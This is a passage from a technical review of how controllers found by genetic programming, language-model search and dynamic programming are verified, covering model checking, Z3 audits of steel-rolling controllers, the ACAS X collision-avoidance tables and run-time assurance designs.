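Much control software deals with logic, such as rules for how two programs share memory, rather than physics. If a program has a limited number of states, a model checker can examine every state it can reach. In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, Katz and Peled (2014) used a model checker as the fitness function of a genetic programming search.

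Katz and Peled graded how well a program met each requirement using four levels, because nearly all random programs are wrong and a plain yes or no would not guide the search. At the lowest level, no run of the program satisfies the requirement. At the second, some runs do. At the third, the program fails only if it keeps making the wrong choice forever. At the highest, every run satisfies the requirement.

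They tried this on mutual exclusion, the problem of preventing two programs from using a shared resource at the same time. A program that never uses the resource is safe but useless, so their list also included progress requirements, such as that a program that requests the resource eventually gets it. Meeting these added nothing to the score while the safety requirement failed. In one search, a candidate scoring 94.34 was safe but could leave one program waiting for ever. A mutation added a line, which slightly lowered the score because of a length penalty. A second mutation used the new line, and the score rose to 96.70 with every requirement met. Other searches found solutions that are arguably simpler than a well-known textbook algorithm.

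Katz and Peled also used the SMT solver Z3. In one task, a program had to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without overflowing the computer's memory cells. The first candidate added the numbers and halved the sum. With eight-bit cells, which hold values up to 255, 200 and 100 add up to 44 instead of 300, so the result is 22 instead of 150. Z3 returned a pair of large numbers as a counterexample. The second candidate halved each number first, but this gives 3 instead of 4 for the average of 3 and 5, because both halves lose their remainder. The third combined the binary digits directly, and Z3 proved it correct for every possible pair. A similar overflow gave Feldt's aircraft-braking programs false perfect scores, and a solver that modelled the memory cells would have exposed it.

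The method can also find errors in existing programs. Katz and Peled took α-core, a published protocol for coordinating many processes, and evolved arrangements of processes until one made it fail. They then evolved the protocol until it passed, which required changing one condition. But the protocol must work for any number of processes, and no general procedure can check that. They accepted the repair after it passed on the failing arrangements collected so far, which is thorough testing but not a proof.

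Fuzzy controllers also suit formal proof because their output is a fairly simple function of their inputs. In the fuzzy governor described earlier, one rule added 2 units of fuel, another added 10, and the command was a weighted average of the two. Any weighted average of 2 and 10 lies between them, so we know without testing any speeds that the governor never adds more than 10 units while only these two rules apply.

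*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) applies the idea to genetic fuzzy trees, the technique behind the air-combat agent ALPHA. The researchers trained a controller for the defenders in a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, where six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank face 16 fast attackers. When the game's own software controls both sides, the defenders lose, and at least seven attackers survive on average. The controller had three separate two-input fuzzy systems for moving, shooting and healing, and a tree of three more for the tank, whose shells can also hurt its own side.

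They wrote four behavioural requirements in formal logic and checked the trained controller against them with Z3 and JKind, a model checker that can handle an unlimited number of states. Where the controller broke a requirement, they used the counterexample to correct the controller, then proved that the new version complied. They say a designer can generally either edit the fuzzy system directly, which is possible because its labels and rules have meanings, or penalise the violation and retrain. The battle is only a game, though, and an aircraft system would need far more than four requirements.

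### Proofs for 174 steel-rolling controllers

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of proofs for controllers found by search. The task is hot steel rolling, in which a mill flattens a slab in a series of passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It should reach the target thickness with the right temperature and grain size, without overloading the mill.

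A language model, nearly always Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the controllers as short Python programs. In each round it proposed three strategies, picked one and turned it into code. A simulator ran the program on eight scenarios and produced a detailed report of where the program lost points, which the model used in the next round. Siboni and colleagues ran 52 separate searches, totalling 730 rounds. For comparison, they hand-wrote a controller with three simple rules, one of which was to wait ten seconds between passes whatever the conditions.

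| Measure | Written by hand | Best from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 8 scenarios used in the search | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Average score, 81 further scenarios | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| Average temperature error | 38.8 °C | 7.7 °C |
| Average grain-size error | 7.8 μm | 6.3 μm |
| Force or torque violations in the 81 scenarios | 4 | 13 |
| Jobs finished, out of 42 under new conditions | 40 | 37 |

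The best controller came from a single lucky search. The median search had a best score of 30.4, so more than half of the searches did worse than the three handwritten rules. Siboni and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget into searches of 10 to 20 rounds worked about as well as any other division. They also found that restarting the search after varying numbers of rounds worked nearly as well as the best division, without having to know that division in advance.

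They then audited 174 controllers, 18 from the search that found the winner and 156 from the restart schedule. The audit has five parts: checks on the code's structure, bounds on its outputs, a list of 11 requirements, proofs by Z3, and trials on 207 inputs for whatever Z3 cannot handle. It takes about a twentieth of a second per controller. Z3 proved three safety requirements for all 174. The controller never outputs a reduction that would make the slab thinner than its target, a reduction above the limit per pass, or a negative reduction.

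This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulator already excludes any reduction that would break these requirements. At each step it gives the controller a mask, which lists the reductions currently allowed. The translator that converts the Python code for Z3 could not follow how any of the 174 programs used the mask to choose a reduction. The three proofs therefore seem to show only that every reduction on the list is safe, and they are the same for every program. The random trials test whether a program picks from the list, and the simulator enforces the list anyway. This is a sound way to build a safe system, but the safety is mainly due to the people who designed the mask.

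Results varied more for requirements that depended on the programs themselves. For 98 programs, Z3 proved that smaller grains never lead to a shorter wait. For 45, it proved that a higher rolling force never leads to a higher speed; it found counterexamples to this second requirement for two programs and could not decide the rest. In the trials, 92 programs never changed their rolling speed in response to force or temperature.

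The best controller's 13 violations are consistent with its proofs, because the requirements limit what the controller can command, not the force and torque that result. The score penalised overloads but did not forbid them, so the search could select a controller that caused a few overloads if it produced better steel. In 11 of the 13 cases the mill exceeded its torque limit, which happened only once under the handwritten rules.

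On 5 of the 42 jobs under new conditions, the best controller stalled before finishing. In one, it was rolling a 100-millimetre slab down to 2 millimetres and had reached 5.400015 millimetres. The mask allowed a reduction of up to 3.4 millimetres, and one of the program's rules finishes the job in one pass if the remaining reduction is within that limit. The remainder was 3.400015 millimetres, so the rule did not apply. The next rule removes about a tenth of the thickness, which came to 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 millimetre, so the thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the same request until time ran out.

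None of the 11 requirements covers progress, and a controller that stands still satisfies all three that Z3 proved. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding one line that makes the controller request at least 1 millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the mask allows a 1-millimetre pass. Katz and Peled's list included progress requirements from the start, and Verdier and Mazo's conditions require the plant to reach its goal. A stall in steel rolling would probably waste a slab, but a stall in a landing controller would be far more dangerous.

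Siboni and colleagues also recommend keeping several controllers, simulating each on every new job and using the best. Four controllers chosen from the restart schedule's pool finished all 42 jobs. This approach helps with stalls that the simulator can reproduce, but the mill then depends on the simulator every day, not just during development.

Auditing so many programs revealed five faults in the audit software. The most serious was in the translator, which sometimes failed to translate a change to a quantity and kept the old value. As a result, Z3 "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never leads to a smaller reduction. The best controller was among them, yet it sets a reduction of 2.0 millimetres at a thickness of 7.00 and only 0.7 at 7.05. The random trials also missed this. All 174 controllers had passed another requirement because the software compared a formula with itself.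 The team fixed these faults before publishing and concludes that verification tools for generated code "need tests of their own".

### Neural networks

An evolved neural network is also a formula, so a solver can in principle prove properties of it. Suppose one neuron outputs max(0, x) and another outputs max(0, −x). If the network adds −4 times the first output to 4 times the second, it computes u = −4x, the controller from the start of this section. A person can see this at once, but a verifier has to work through the network layer by layer.

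To show that x falls whenever it is between 2 and 3, the verifier first bounds each part of the calculation. The first neuron's output is between 2 and 3 and the second's is zero, so u is between −12 and −8. Since x² is between 4 and 9, dx/dt = x² + u is between −8 and 1. This range includes positive values, so it doesn't prove that x falls, and the verifier splits the range of x at 2.5. In the lower half dx/dt is at most 6.25 − 8 = −1.75, and in the upper half it is at most 9 − 10 = −1, so x falls throughout the range.

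Splitting takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. If each variable needs ten slices, one variable gives 10 boxes, four give 10,000 and twelve give a trillion. Modern verifiers compute tighter bounds and split only where necessary, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Networks also switch between many formulas. A solver could check the formulas of the ten-neuron governor described earlier one at a time, but not the billions that a larger network can have.

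Proving something about a network alone is much easier than proving that the plant it controls stays safe. To prove the plant safe, the verifier has to follow the plant and the network together through many time steps, and its bounds get looser with each step. Developers compare tools for the two tasks in separate competitions. VNN-COMP, for networks alone, has included image classifiers with millions of parameters. For these, the tools usually have to determine whether small changes to one particular image can alter the classifier's answer. In ARCH-COMP's category for networks that control a plant, the plants up to 2024 had at most 12 state variables, and the networks typically had a few hundred neurons or fewer.

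A small evolved governor is well within that size, but a large network that reads camera images is not, because nobody has an exact model of how every possible scene produces an image. Developers can also avoid the problem by converting a trained network into a decision tree, which is easier to verify, but the proof then covers only the tree, so they have to deploy the tree. Other researchers have used networks in the search-and-counterexample loop, but Verdier and Mazo prefer formulas because they are shorter and give more insight.

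### What a proof assumes

Every proof described here starts from a model of the plant. If the x² in the first example is really 1.5x², then with u = −4x, V grows whenever x is above 2.67, even though the proof was correct for the modelled plant. Engineers can guard against this by proving the requirement for a range of models. If the factor on x² lies anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, u = −4x still meets the requirement, since 1.2 · 3 is less than 4. Verdier and Mazo did something similar for the pendulum on a cart by allowing an unknown disturbance in its angular acceleration. The search took 24 seconds on average instead of 12, which is little extra time for a much more useful proof. Engineers still have to measure the real plant to decide how wide the range should be.

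Most of these proofs also assume exact sensing. Suppose the sensor in the first example reads 0.1 too low, so the controller computes u = −4 · (x − 0.1). If x starts at 1, it falls towards 0.103 and stays just outside the target zone it was proved to reach. A proof can account for this error by including it as another unknown within limits. Siboni and colleagues only tested the effect of sensor error. With random measurement errors of up to 5 per cent, their selected controllers scored lower but finished every job.

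The list of properties is the hardest part to check, because a solver cannot detect a missing requirement. The hazard assessment required for certification is a good place to start, since every listed hazard should lead to at least one property. For the steel mill, listing overload as a hazard would have led to a property about torque. Engineers can also test the list on a controller they know is useless. A controller that always outputs a reduction of zero satisfies all three safety properties that Z3 proved, so this test would have shown that the list was incomplete.

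Finally, the program that runs has to match the formula in the proof. A computer updates its command at intervals, and if the controller u = −4x updated only every 0.6 seconds, x would swing more and more widely around zero instead of settling. Verdier and Mazo included the sampling interval in their 2018 proofs for this reason. Their original rule for choosing commands was also too slow to compute while the system ran, so they replaced it with a simpler one that the solver could also check.

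Rounding a controller's constants can invalidate its proof. Verdier and colleagues proved their controllers with constants of six significant figures but printed them with three to save space, so an engineer who copied the printed aircraft controller into a flight computer would be using one that nobody had proved. The developer should therefore run the proof on the exact constants in the archived source code. The developer should also test the compiled program on the flight computer, because rounding there could still push a value across a threshold, as the last 0.000015 millimetres did in the rolling mill.

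## What does the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X show?

ACAS X is probably the closest aviation has come to approving a controller found by search. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, advises the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. A computer calculated this advice by dynamic programming and stored it in large tables of numbers, so the developers had to justify a decision rule that no engineer had written.

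### Why engineers handed the rules to a computer

The older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), uses handwritten rules and is compulsory on large airliners worldwide. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA, describes how these rules grew over several decades. Engineers no longer knew the reasons for some of them, and correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects elsewhere. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) quotes Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, as saying that only a small group of people really understood the code. More than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came when the two aircraft were safely and intentionally separated.

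Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed dividing the work differently. Engineers would describe how aircraft, pilots and sensors behave, and rate how bad each outcome is. A computer would then find the best advice for every situation.

### How the computer finds the best advice

The description is a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a penalty for each action or outcome, and the probability of moving from any state to any other after a given action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The 2010 prototype described each state with five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left until the aircraft meet horizontally, and the advisory already in force.

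The prototype's cost for an encounter was

c = C + λ · A

where C is 1 if the aircraft come dangerously close and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system alerts the pilot and 0 otherwise. "Dangerously close" has an official definition, the near mid-air collision, which means within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The factor λ sets how much an unnecessary alert matters. In an example that Castle gave in 2014, a near-collision scored −1, an alert −0.01, and a state with no conflict earned a tiny reward of 0.0001. With those weights, an alert is worth giving if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point.

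Dynamic programming computes the expected cost J of taking action a in state s by working backwards from the end of the encounter:

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the minimum assumes that the system will choose the best action a′ in that state.

A small example shows the procedure. Suppose the difference in altitude changes in steps of 100 feet, and each turn the system either waits or alerts. If it waits, the difference grows by one step with probability 1/4, shrinks by one step with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same, except that from zero it grows with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays at zero. If it alerts, the difference grows by one step with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays the same. Each alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and a difference of zero after the last turn carries a penalty of 1.

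| Turns left | Altitude difference | Cost of waiting | Cost of alerting | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ft | 0.5 | 0.26 | alert |
| 1 | 100 ft | 0.25 | 0.01 | alert |
| 1 | 200 ft | 0 | 0.01 | wait |
| 2 | 0 ft | 0.135 | 0.0825 | alert |
| 2 | 100 ft | 0.07 | 0.0125 | alert |
| 2 | 200 ft | 0.0025 | 0.01 | wait |

The computer fills in the rows for one turn left, then uses the lower cost in each to compute the rows for two turns left. At 100 feet with two turns left, for example, the expected cost of waiting is ¼ · 0.26 + ½ · 0.01 + ¼ · 0 = 0.07. At 200 feet with two turns left there is some danger, but waiting has the lower cost because the system can still alert on the next turn. The method avoids many needless alerts this way.

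Even when the arithmetic is correct, the advice is only as sensible as the costs. If an alert cost 0.3 instead of 0.01, the best action at 100 feet with one turn left would be to wait, accepting a one-in-four chance of a near-collision.

### The tables consulted in flight

A realistic encounter has more variables than this procedure can handle at once. Kochenderfer and colleagues counted 11 for two aircraft that can both turn and climb. With 21 values for each variable, the table would have 3.5 × 10¹⁴ states. They suggested treating horizontal and vertical motion separately. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines a version of ACAS X that also has two tables.

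The first has 698,819 points, which is 187 directions of relative motion times 37 relative speeds times 101 distances. The second has 38,053,125 points. Dividing that total by 45 altitude differences, 25 vertical speeds for each of the two aircraft and 33 advisory states leaves a factor of 41. This is probably the number of values for the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds, since a simplified system modelled on ACAS X uses those same values.

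In the 2010 proposal, the first table gives the probability of each possible meeting time, and the system uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the costs in the second table. In the miniature example, suppose the altitude difference is 100 feet and there is a 60 per cent chance that one turn remains and a 40 per cent chance that two remain. The average cost is then 0.6 · 0.25 + 0.4 · 0.07 = 0.178 for waiting and 0.011 for alerting.

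ACAS X repeats its lookup every second, interpolating between the nearest points in the tables. It then adjusts the scores for factors the tables omit, such as closeness to the ground or coordination with the other aircraft's equipment, and picks the advisory with the best score. There are 16 advisories, from "do not climb faster than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500", plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

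### An optimal table that lost to the old rules

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested their first prototype against TCAS in 500,000 simulated encounters. Their simulator was more detailed than the model they had used to compute the table.

| System | Encounters with an alert | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 311 |
| TCAS | 51.1% | 17 |
| 2010 prototype | 13.1% | 42 |

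The prototype alerted about a quarter as often as TCAS, but had more than twice as many near-collisions. Its table was optimal under the assumptions that aircraft met head-on, sensors made no errors, and the system could not change an advisory after issuing it. In one encounter, it advised the pilot to descend below a climbing intruder. The intruder then levelled off, and the two aircraft came too close. TCAS also advised a descent, but strengthened the advisory as the situation changed, and the aircraft passed each other safely.

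This is another example of the reality gap, although no random search was involved. The researchers listed the missing features and expected large gains from adding them. They treated the result as a demonstration of the method, not as a design to install.

### How the developers answered the worry about certification

Kochenderfer and colleagues recognised in 2010 that certifying such logic would be a particular concern, because an engineer might be unable to understand it directly. One option was to use the table only as a guide for people writing new rules. Certification would then change little, but the handwritten rules would perform less well and take longer to develop. The other option was to put the table itself on the aircraft, but then, they wrote, the safety community would need confidence in the method that had produced it.

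They expected the second route to work because people could still check most of what surrounded the table. The models of pilots, aircraft and sensors came from operational data, so experts could dispute them. The costs were a short list of numbers. The program that looks up and combines the entries would be short enough to review as ordinary software. The table as a whole would have to be validated in flight tests and millions of simulated encounters, as TCAS had been. Plots of the advice for selected situations would give engineers some insight into the table's behaviour, though not a line-by-line explanation.

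The FAA began formal research in 2009. The developers then worked in numbered cycles, each time recomputing the tables, simulating encounters, looking for bad advice and changing the models or penalties. They had reached Run 12 by June 2014, and Jeannin and colleagues examined Run 13. RTCA and EUROCAE published the finished requirements in September 2018 as DO-385 and ED-256. *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, a 2026 opinion article by former air traffic manager Bianco, credits years of analysis, simulation, flight testing and negotiation among manufacturers, airlines, regulators and unions.

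Kochenderfer and colleagues also expected a common table to reduce the effort manufacturers need to implement the logic and to show that their equipment matches the specification. The whole industry can examine once whether the table gives good advice, whereas a company that evolved its own controller would have to check that controller's advice alone, probably with less money and fewer outside reviewers.

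### Safety and alert rates against TCAS

The results had improved a good deal by Run 12. Castle reported that when ACAS X combined several sources of tracking data, the probability of a near-collision was about 40 to 60 per cent of that with TCAS, and ACAS X issued 30 to 40 per cent fewer advisories. The same article mentions simulations suggesting that ACAS X would be 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near-collisions, but the results it presents show that ACAS X roughly halved the risk.

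The most thorough comparison is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and the change proposal revised it after the standard was published. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, simulated the equivalent of the close encounters in about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 per cent greater than that of the latest version of TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 per cent greater when one of the two pilots ignored the advisory. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories.

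TCAS was still slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. It also issued advisories in 97 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 85 per cent for ACAS Xa. In all the very close encounters where ACAS Xa issued no advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from this. Its report recommended accepting ACAS Xa, telling pilots about this behaviour in training, and monitoring the system in service.

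EUROCONTROL simulated only the encounters expected in 30 billion hours of flying, which is sensible because the system matters only when aircraft are close. Thirty billion is ten times the number of failure-free hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the simulation is not equivalent to that many hours of testing. The encounters were generated from a statistical model based on 12 million hours of radar recordings, about one recorded hour for every 2,500 hours represented. The recordings came from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and the model did not explicitly allow for future changes in traffic.

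The simulated pilots may also follow instructions more closely than real pilots do. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite radar monitoring around Boston in which only 13 per cent of pilots responded to TCAS as quickly and strongly as its designers had assumed. In 24 per cent of cases, the pilot moved in the opposite direction to the one TCAS instructed, sometimes probably because the other aircraft was in sight. EUROCONTROL's finding that ACAS Xa performs better when a pilot does not respond is therefore at least as important as the headline figure.

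### A proof about 649 billion situations

Two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help, so no one can prove that ACAS X always prevents near-collisions. Jeannin and colleagues instead asked when each advisory is certain to prevent one, and whether the system's tables give such an advisory whenever one exists.

They first worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning all the positions and speeds of an intruder for which the advisory prevents a near-collision if the pilot follows it. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model requires the pilot to accelerate upwards with at least a quarter of the force of gravity, or 8.04 feet per second squared. If the pilot reacts at once, the height gained after t seconds is at least

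25t − 25²/(2 · 8.04)

once the aircraft has reached its climbing speed. After 20 seconds that is 461 feet. An intruder that is flying level 100 feet higher and meets the aircraft at that moment will pass 361 feet below it, so it is in the safe region.

Real pilots take time to react, so the model lets the pilot do anything for the first three seconds, including accelerating downwards at a third of g. In the worst case, the aircraft is only 174 feet above its original height after 20 seconds. It passes within 74 feet of the same intruder, which counts as a near-collision. The intruder is therefore no longer in the safe region, although most pilots would avoid it comfortably.

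Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that advisories chosen from these regions always prevent near-collisions in their model. The proof does not depend on the tables, so it remains valid when the developers recompute them. The team then compared the regions with the tables' advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values. This was feasible because each comparison needed only simple arithmetic, not a flight simulation.

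With a three-second delay, 97.7 per cent of the combinations produced no counterexample. This figure includes both combinations in which the advisory was proved safe and those in which no available advisory would have been provably safe. The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion combinations, were counterexamples in which a different advisory would have been safer for aircraft flying straight. These percentages are shares of points in a grid and do not measure how often such situations occur in real traffic.

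In one counterexample, the aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet higher that was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would have passed through the same altitude well before they met horizontally. The table's advisory was "do not climb", which levelled the aircraft off in the intruder's path and led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and began improving them. In another case, the table gave no advisory although the intruder was only 150 feet away horizontally and descending fast from 1,000 feet above.

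Many counterexamples may be harmless in practice because the model assumes that a pilot follows one advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The analysis is too optimistic in other ways, since it assumes that the sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The proof therefore does not cover an intruder that is responding to its own collision-avoidance system. The comparison also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight to account for the ground and to coordinate with other aircraft.

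Checking only the grid points can also miss choices the system makes between them, where it interpolates the costs. Suppose climbing has a cost of 0 at one point and 1 at the next, descending has costs of 1 and 0, and level flight has a cost of 0.4 at both. Level flight is not the best choice at either point. Halfway between them, climbing and descending both have an interpolated cost of 0.5, so the system will choose level flight. Jeannin and colleagues proposed methods for checking whole cells of the grid, but had not yet applied them to the full tables.

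They also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The optimiser could give unsafe advisories a penalty large enough to rule them out, or the system could add such a penalty in flight. A separate check could also replace an unsafe advisory just before it reached the pilot, which is a form of run-time assurance.

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, gives a remote pilot instructions to turn. NASA's Ikhana drone has carried it in flight demonstrations. ACAS Xu's tables are inconveniently large for certified aircraft computers, which have little memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables' scores. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that this cut storage by a factor of 1,000 without making performance worse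 in simulation.

A network trained in the usual way to minimise its average error could get most scores nearly right and still give the wrong advice, because two advisories often have almost equal scores. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore penalise errors that make the best advisory look worse than it is, or another advisory look better, at least 40 times as heavily as other errors.

Because some ACAS X designs were not public, the researchers demonstrated the method on two simplified systems of their own. The table for one of these, VerticalCAS, has 36.4 million states. Nine small networks reduced it from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and chose the same advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. Part of that reduction comes from limiting the networks to intruders in level flight. A table with the same limit would be 39 times smaller than the original, so the networks compress it about 300-fold.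 The 5.1 per cent of cases where the networks and the table disagree matter more for safety. The networks' advisory in those cases may be just as good, or it may cause a collision, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between the two.

Earlier researchers used a solver called Reluplex to check prototype networks for the drone version. A typical requirement was that the network advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer consider these properties sanity checks, because a network could satisfy all of them and still lead the aircraft into a collision over several steps.

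They therefore followed the whole encounter. They divided the possible states into small cells, used a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell, and computed where the aircraft might be one second later. If no chain of cells led to a near-collision, the system was safe within the limits of the model. They proved both simplified systems safe in this way, and could allow for pilot delay and sensor error. When they let the aircraft accelerate or turn more sharply, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They showed that a designer could restore the guarantee by lowering the penalty for alerts or adding penalties during flight.

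These proofs covered intruders in level flight for VerticalCAS and fixed speeds for HorizontalCAS, the version that advises turns. They are good evidence that verification can work on networks of this size, but not direct evidence about the tables or networks of the real ACAS Xu.

In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a more cautious design for the drone version. A network gives advice in regions where a formal check has shown it agrees closely enough with the table. Elsewhere, the system consults a stored portion of the original table. This saves less memory than using networks alone, but the network does not have to be right everywhere. The table also gives the verifier a precise standard of correct behaviour, which a network evolved from scratch would lack.

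### Approval and use in 2026

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted ACAS Xa into its standards in November 2022, and the FAA accepts it under a technical standard order, TSO-C219. FlightGlobal reported that a European Union law in force since 10 March 2025 lets operators choose between ACAS Xa and the current version of TCAS for aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh over 5.7 tonnes.

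Installing the new system is optional, so its approval is weak evidence of how many aircraft carry it. Bianco writes that airlines are adopting it as they renew their avionics, but gives no number. He also says, without giving evidence, that installed versions use neural networks, while Julian and Kochenderfer describe networks as a suggested replacement for the tables.

Other versions are at an earlier stage. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments in March on a draft standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version. Interest in ACAS Xr grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington in January 2025. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that, in a simulation of the accident, a prototype would have alerted the helicopter's crew to the traffic 73 seconds before impact. As of January 2026, a bill that would make the FAA plan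 for wider use of ACAS X had not yet become law.

The accident also showed the importance of the handwritten rules around the tables, which can block even good advice. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is near the ground. According to the FAA's programme manager, either system would have warned the airliner's crew of traffic but given no instruction.

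### How far the comparison with genetic algorithms holds

Kochenderfer and colleagues considered genetic algorithms as an alternative to dynamic programming in 2010. Nicolas Durand, Alliot and Médioni had already used one to find a neural network that resolved conflicts by turning the aircraft. A genetic algorithm needs no grid, so it can handle more variables than dynamic programming. But it has to estimate each candidate's quality from many simulated encounters, which can make progress very slow. Dynamic programming doesn't need these simulations because it uses the model's probabilities directly.

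This difference helps with assurance as well as speed. A second team that starts from the same model, grid and costs should get the same table, apart from rounding. It can also check each entry separately, because every entry must equal the immediate cost plus the average of the best costs that follow. In the miniature example, 0.0125 is 0.01 + ¼ · 0.01 + ¾ · 0. If every entry passes, the table is optimal for the model. There is no such check for a genetic algorithm's winner, so a reviewer can't tell whether a better or safer candidate was close by. A table computed from exact probabilities also doesn't depend on luck in the trials.

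This advantage holds only within the model. The 2010 prototype had a certificate of this kind and was still less safe than TCAS. The developers found some of its weaknesses by simulating richer encounters, and others later by comparing the tables with an independent proof. An evolved controller would need the same two kinds of check.

Setting the costs also involved a search. Castle said that engineers could "play with these relative weights" until the system behaved as they wanted, and described them reviewing how it responded in important encounters. Each change produced a new table and new simulation results. Castle's account suggests that engineers set the main system's costs by judgement, though it does not rule out automated help. In 2013 Kyle Smith and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, used automated search to tune an experimental version for aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel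 runways.

Such tuning can favour weights that suit the test encounters, so it helps that EUROCONTROL based its own encounters on European radar data. Its trial was not entirely independent, though, because EUROCONTROL adapted its encounter model from one built at Lincoln Laboratory, where research on ACAS X began.

ACAS X was easier to justify as safe than an evolved flight controller would be. It acts only after air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and a pilot carries out its advice. Bad advice can still cause a collision, but the system gives no advice for nearly all of a flight. Its developers could also compare it with TCAS, the working system it was designed to replace, and use TCAS's known record to argue that ACAS X was safer overall. An evolved controller for an airliner's elevator would operate continuously throughout the flight, and its developer would have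 to meet the billion-hour target.

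## What have designs that combine hand-built logic with learned parts achieved?

When engineers cannot thoroughly test or verify a learned controller, they can still limit what it can do by surrounding it with hand-built logic that they can verify. This logic intervenes before the learned part causes harm. The best-known system that uses such logic has pulled 11 or 12 F-16 fighters out of dives, but it guards against mistakes by human pilots and contains no learned part. Learned controllers have flown under similar protection only in experiments, and a design from York that includes a genetic algorithm has been tested only on a simulated engine.

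### Switching to a baseline controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, fully verified baseline controller as backup. A monitor checks the system many times a second and switches to the baseline controller before an accident becomes unavoidable. Aviation engineers call the general method run-time assurance (RTA).

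The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the baseline controller brakes at 6 m/s². The monitor can't predict what the learned controller will do before the next check, so the rule assumes the worst:

1. The learned controller accelerates as hard as it can for 0.1 seconds. The vehicle covers 20 · 0.1 + ½ · 3 · 0.1² = 2.015 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s.
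2. The baseline controller then brakes to a stop, which takes 20.3² / (2 · 6) = 34.34 metres.

The total is about 36.4 metres, so at this speed the learned controller may act only when the wall is further away than that. For speed v, checking period T, maximum acceleration a and braking b, the rule is

distance > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

In the model, a vehicle that starts beyond this distance never hits the wall. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so it applies equally to an evolved formula, a large network or a program full of mistakes.

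Designers need a separate rule for handing control back. Suppose the monitor takes over 36.3 metres from the wall. After one period of braking, the vehicle is 34.33 metres from the wall and travelling at 19.4 m/s. The threshold at that speed is 34.30 metres, so the simple rule would return control at once. If the learned controller then accelerated, the monitor would have to take over again a tenth of a second later. Designers can avoid this jerking by requiring a larger margin before the learned controller resumes.

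### Filtering each command

A filter checks every command from the learned controller, passes safe commands unchanged, and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. Reinforcement learning researchers often call such a filter a shield. For the vehicle, the filter can calculate the highest acceleration that, applied for the next 0.1 seconds, would still leave room to stop.

| Distance to wall at 20 m/s | With the switch | With the filter |
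|---|---|---|
| 37 m | any command allowed | any command allowed |
| 36 m | full braking, 6 m/s² | acceleration of up to 1.96 m/s² allowed |
| 35 m | full braking, 6 m/s² | braking of at least 0.99 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | full braking, 6 m/s² | full braking, 6 m/s² |

A control barrier function is a common way to build a filter. It is a quantity h that stays at or above zero as long as the plant is safe. For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, or d − v²/12. The filter lets h fall no faster than γh per second, where γ is a number that the designer chooses. The permitted rate of fall therefore shrinks to zero as h does, and h never becomes negative. Since h changes at the rate −v − va/6, the acceleration a must satisfy

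a ≤ 6 · (γh/v − 1)

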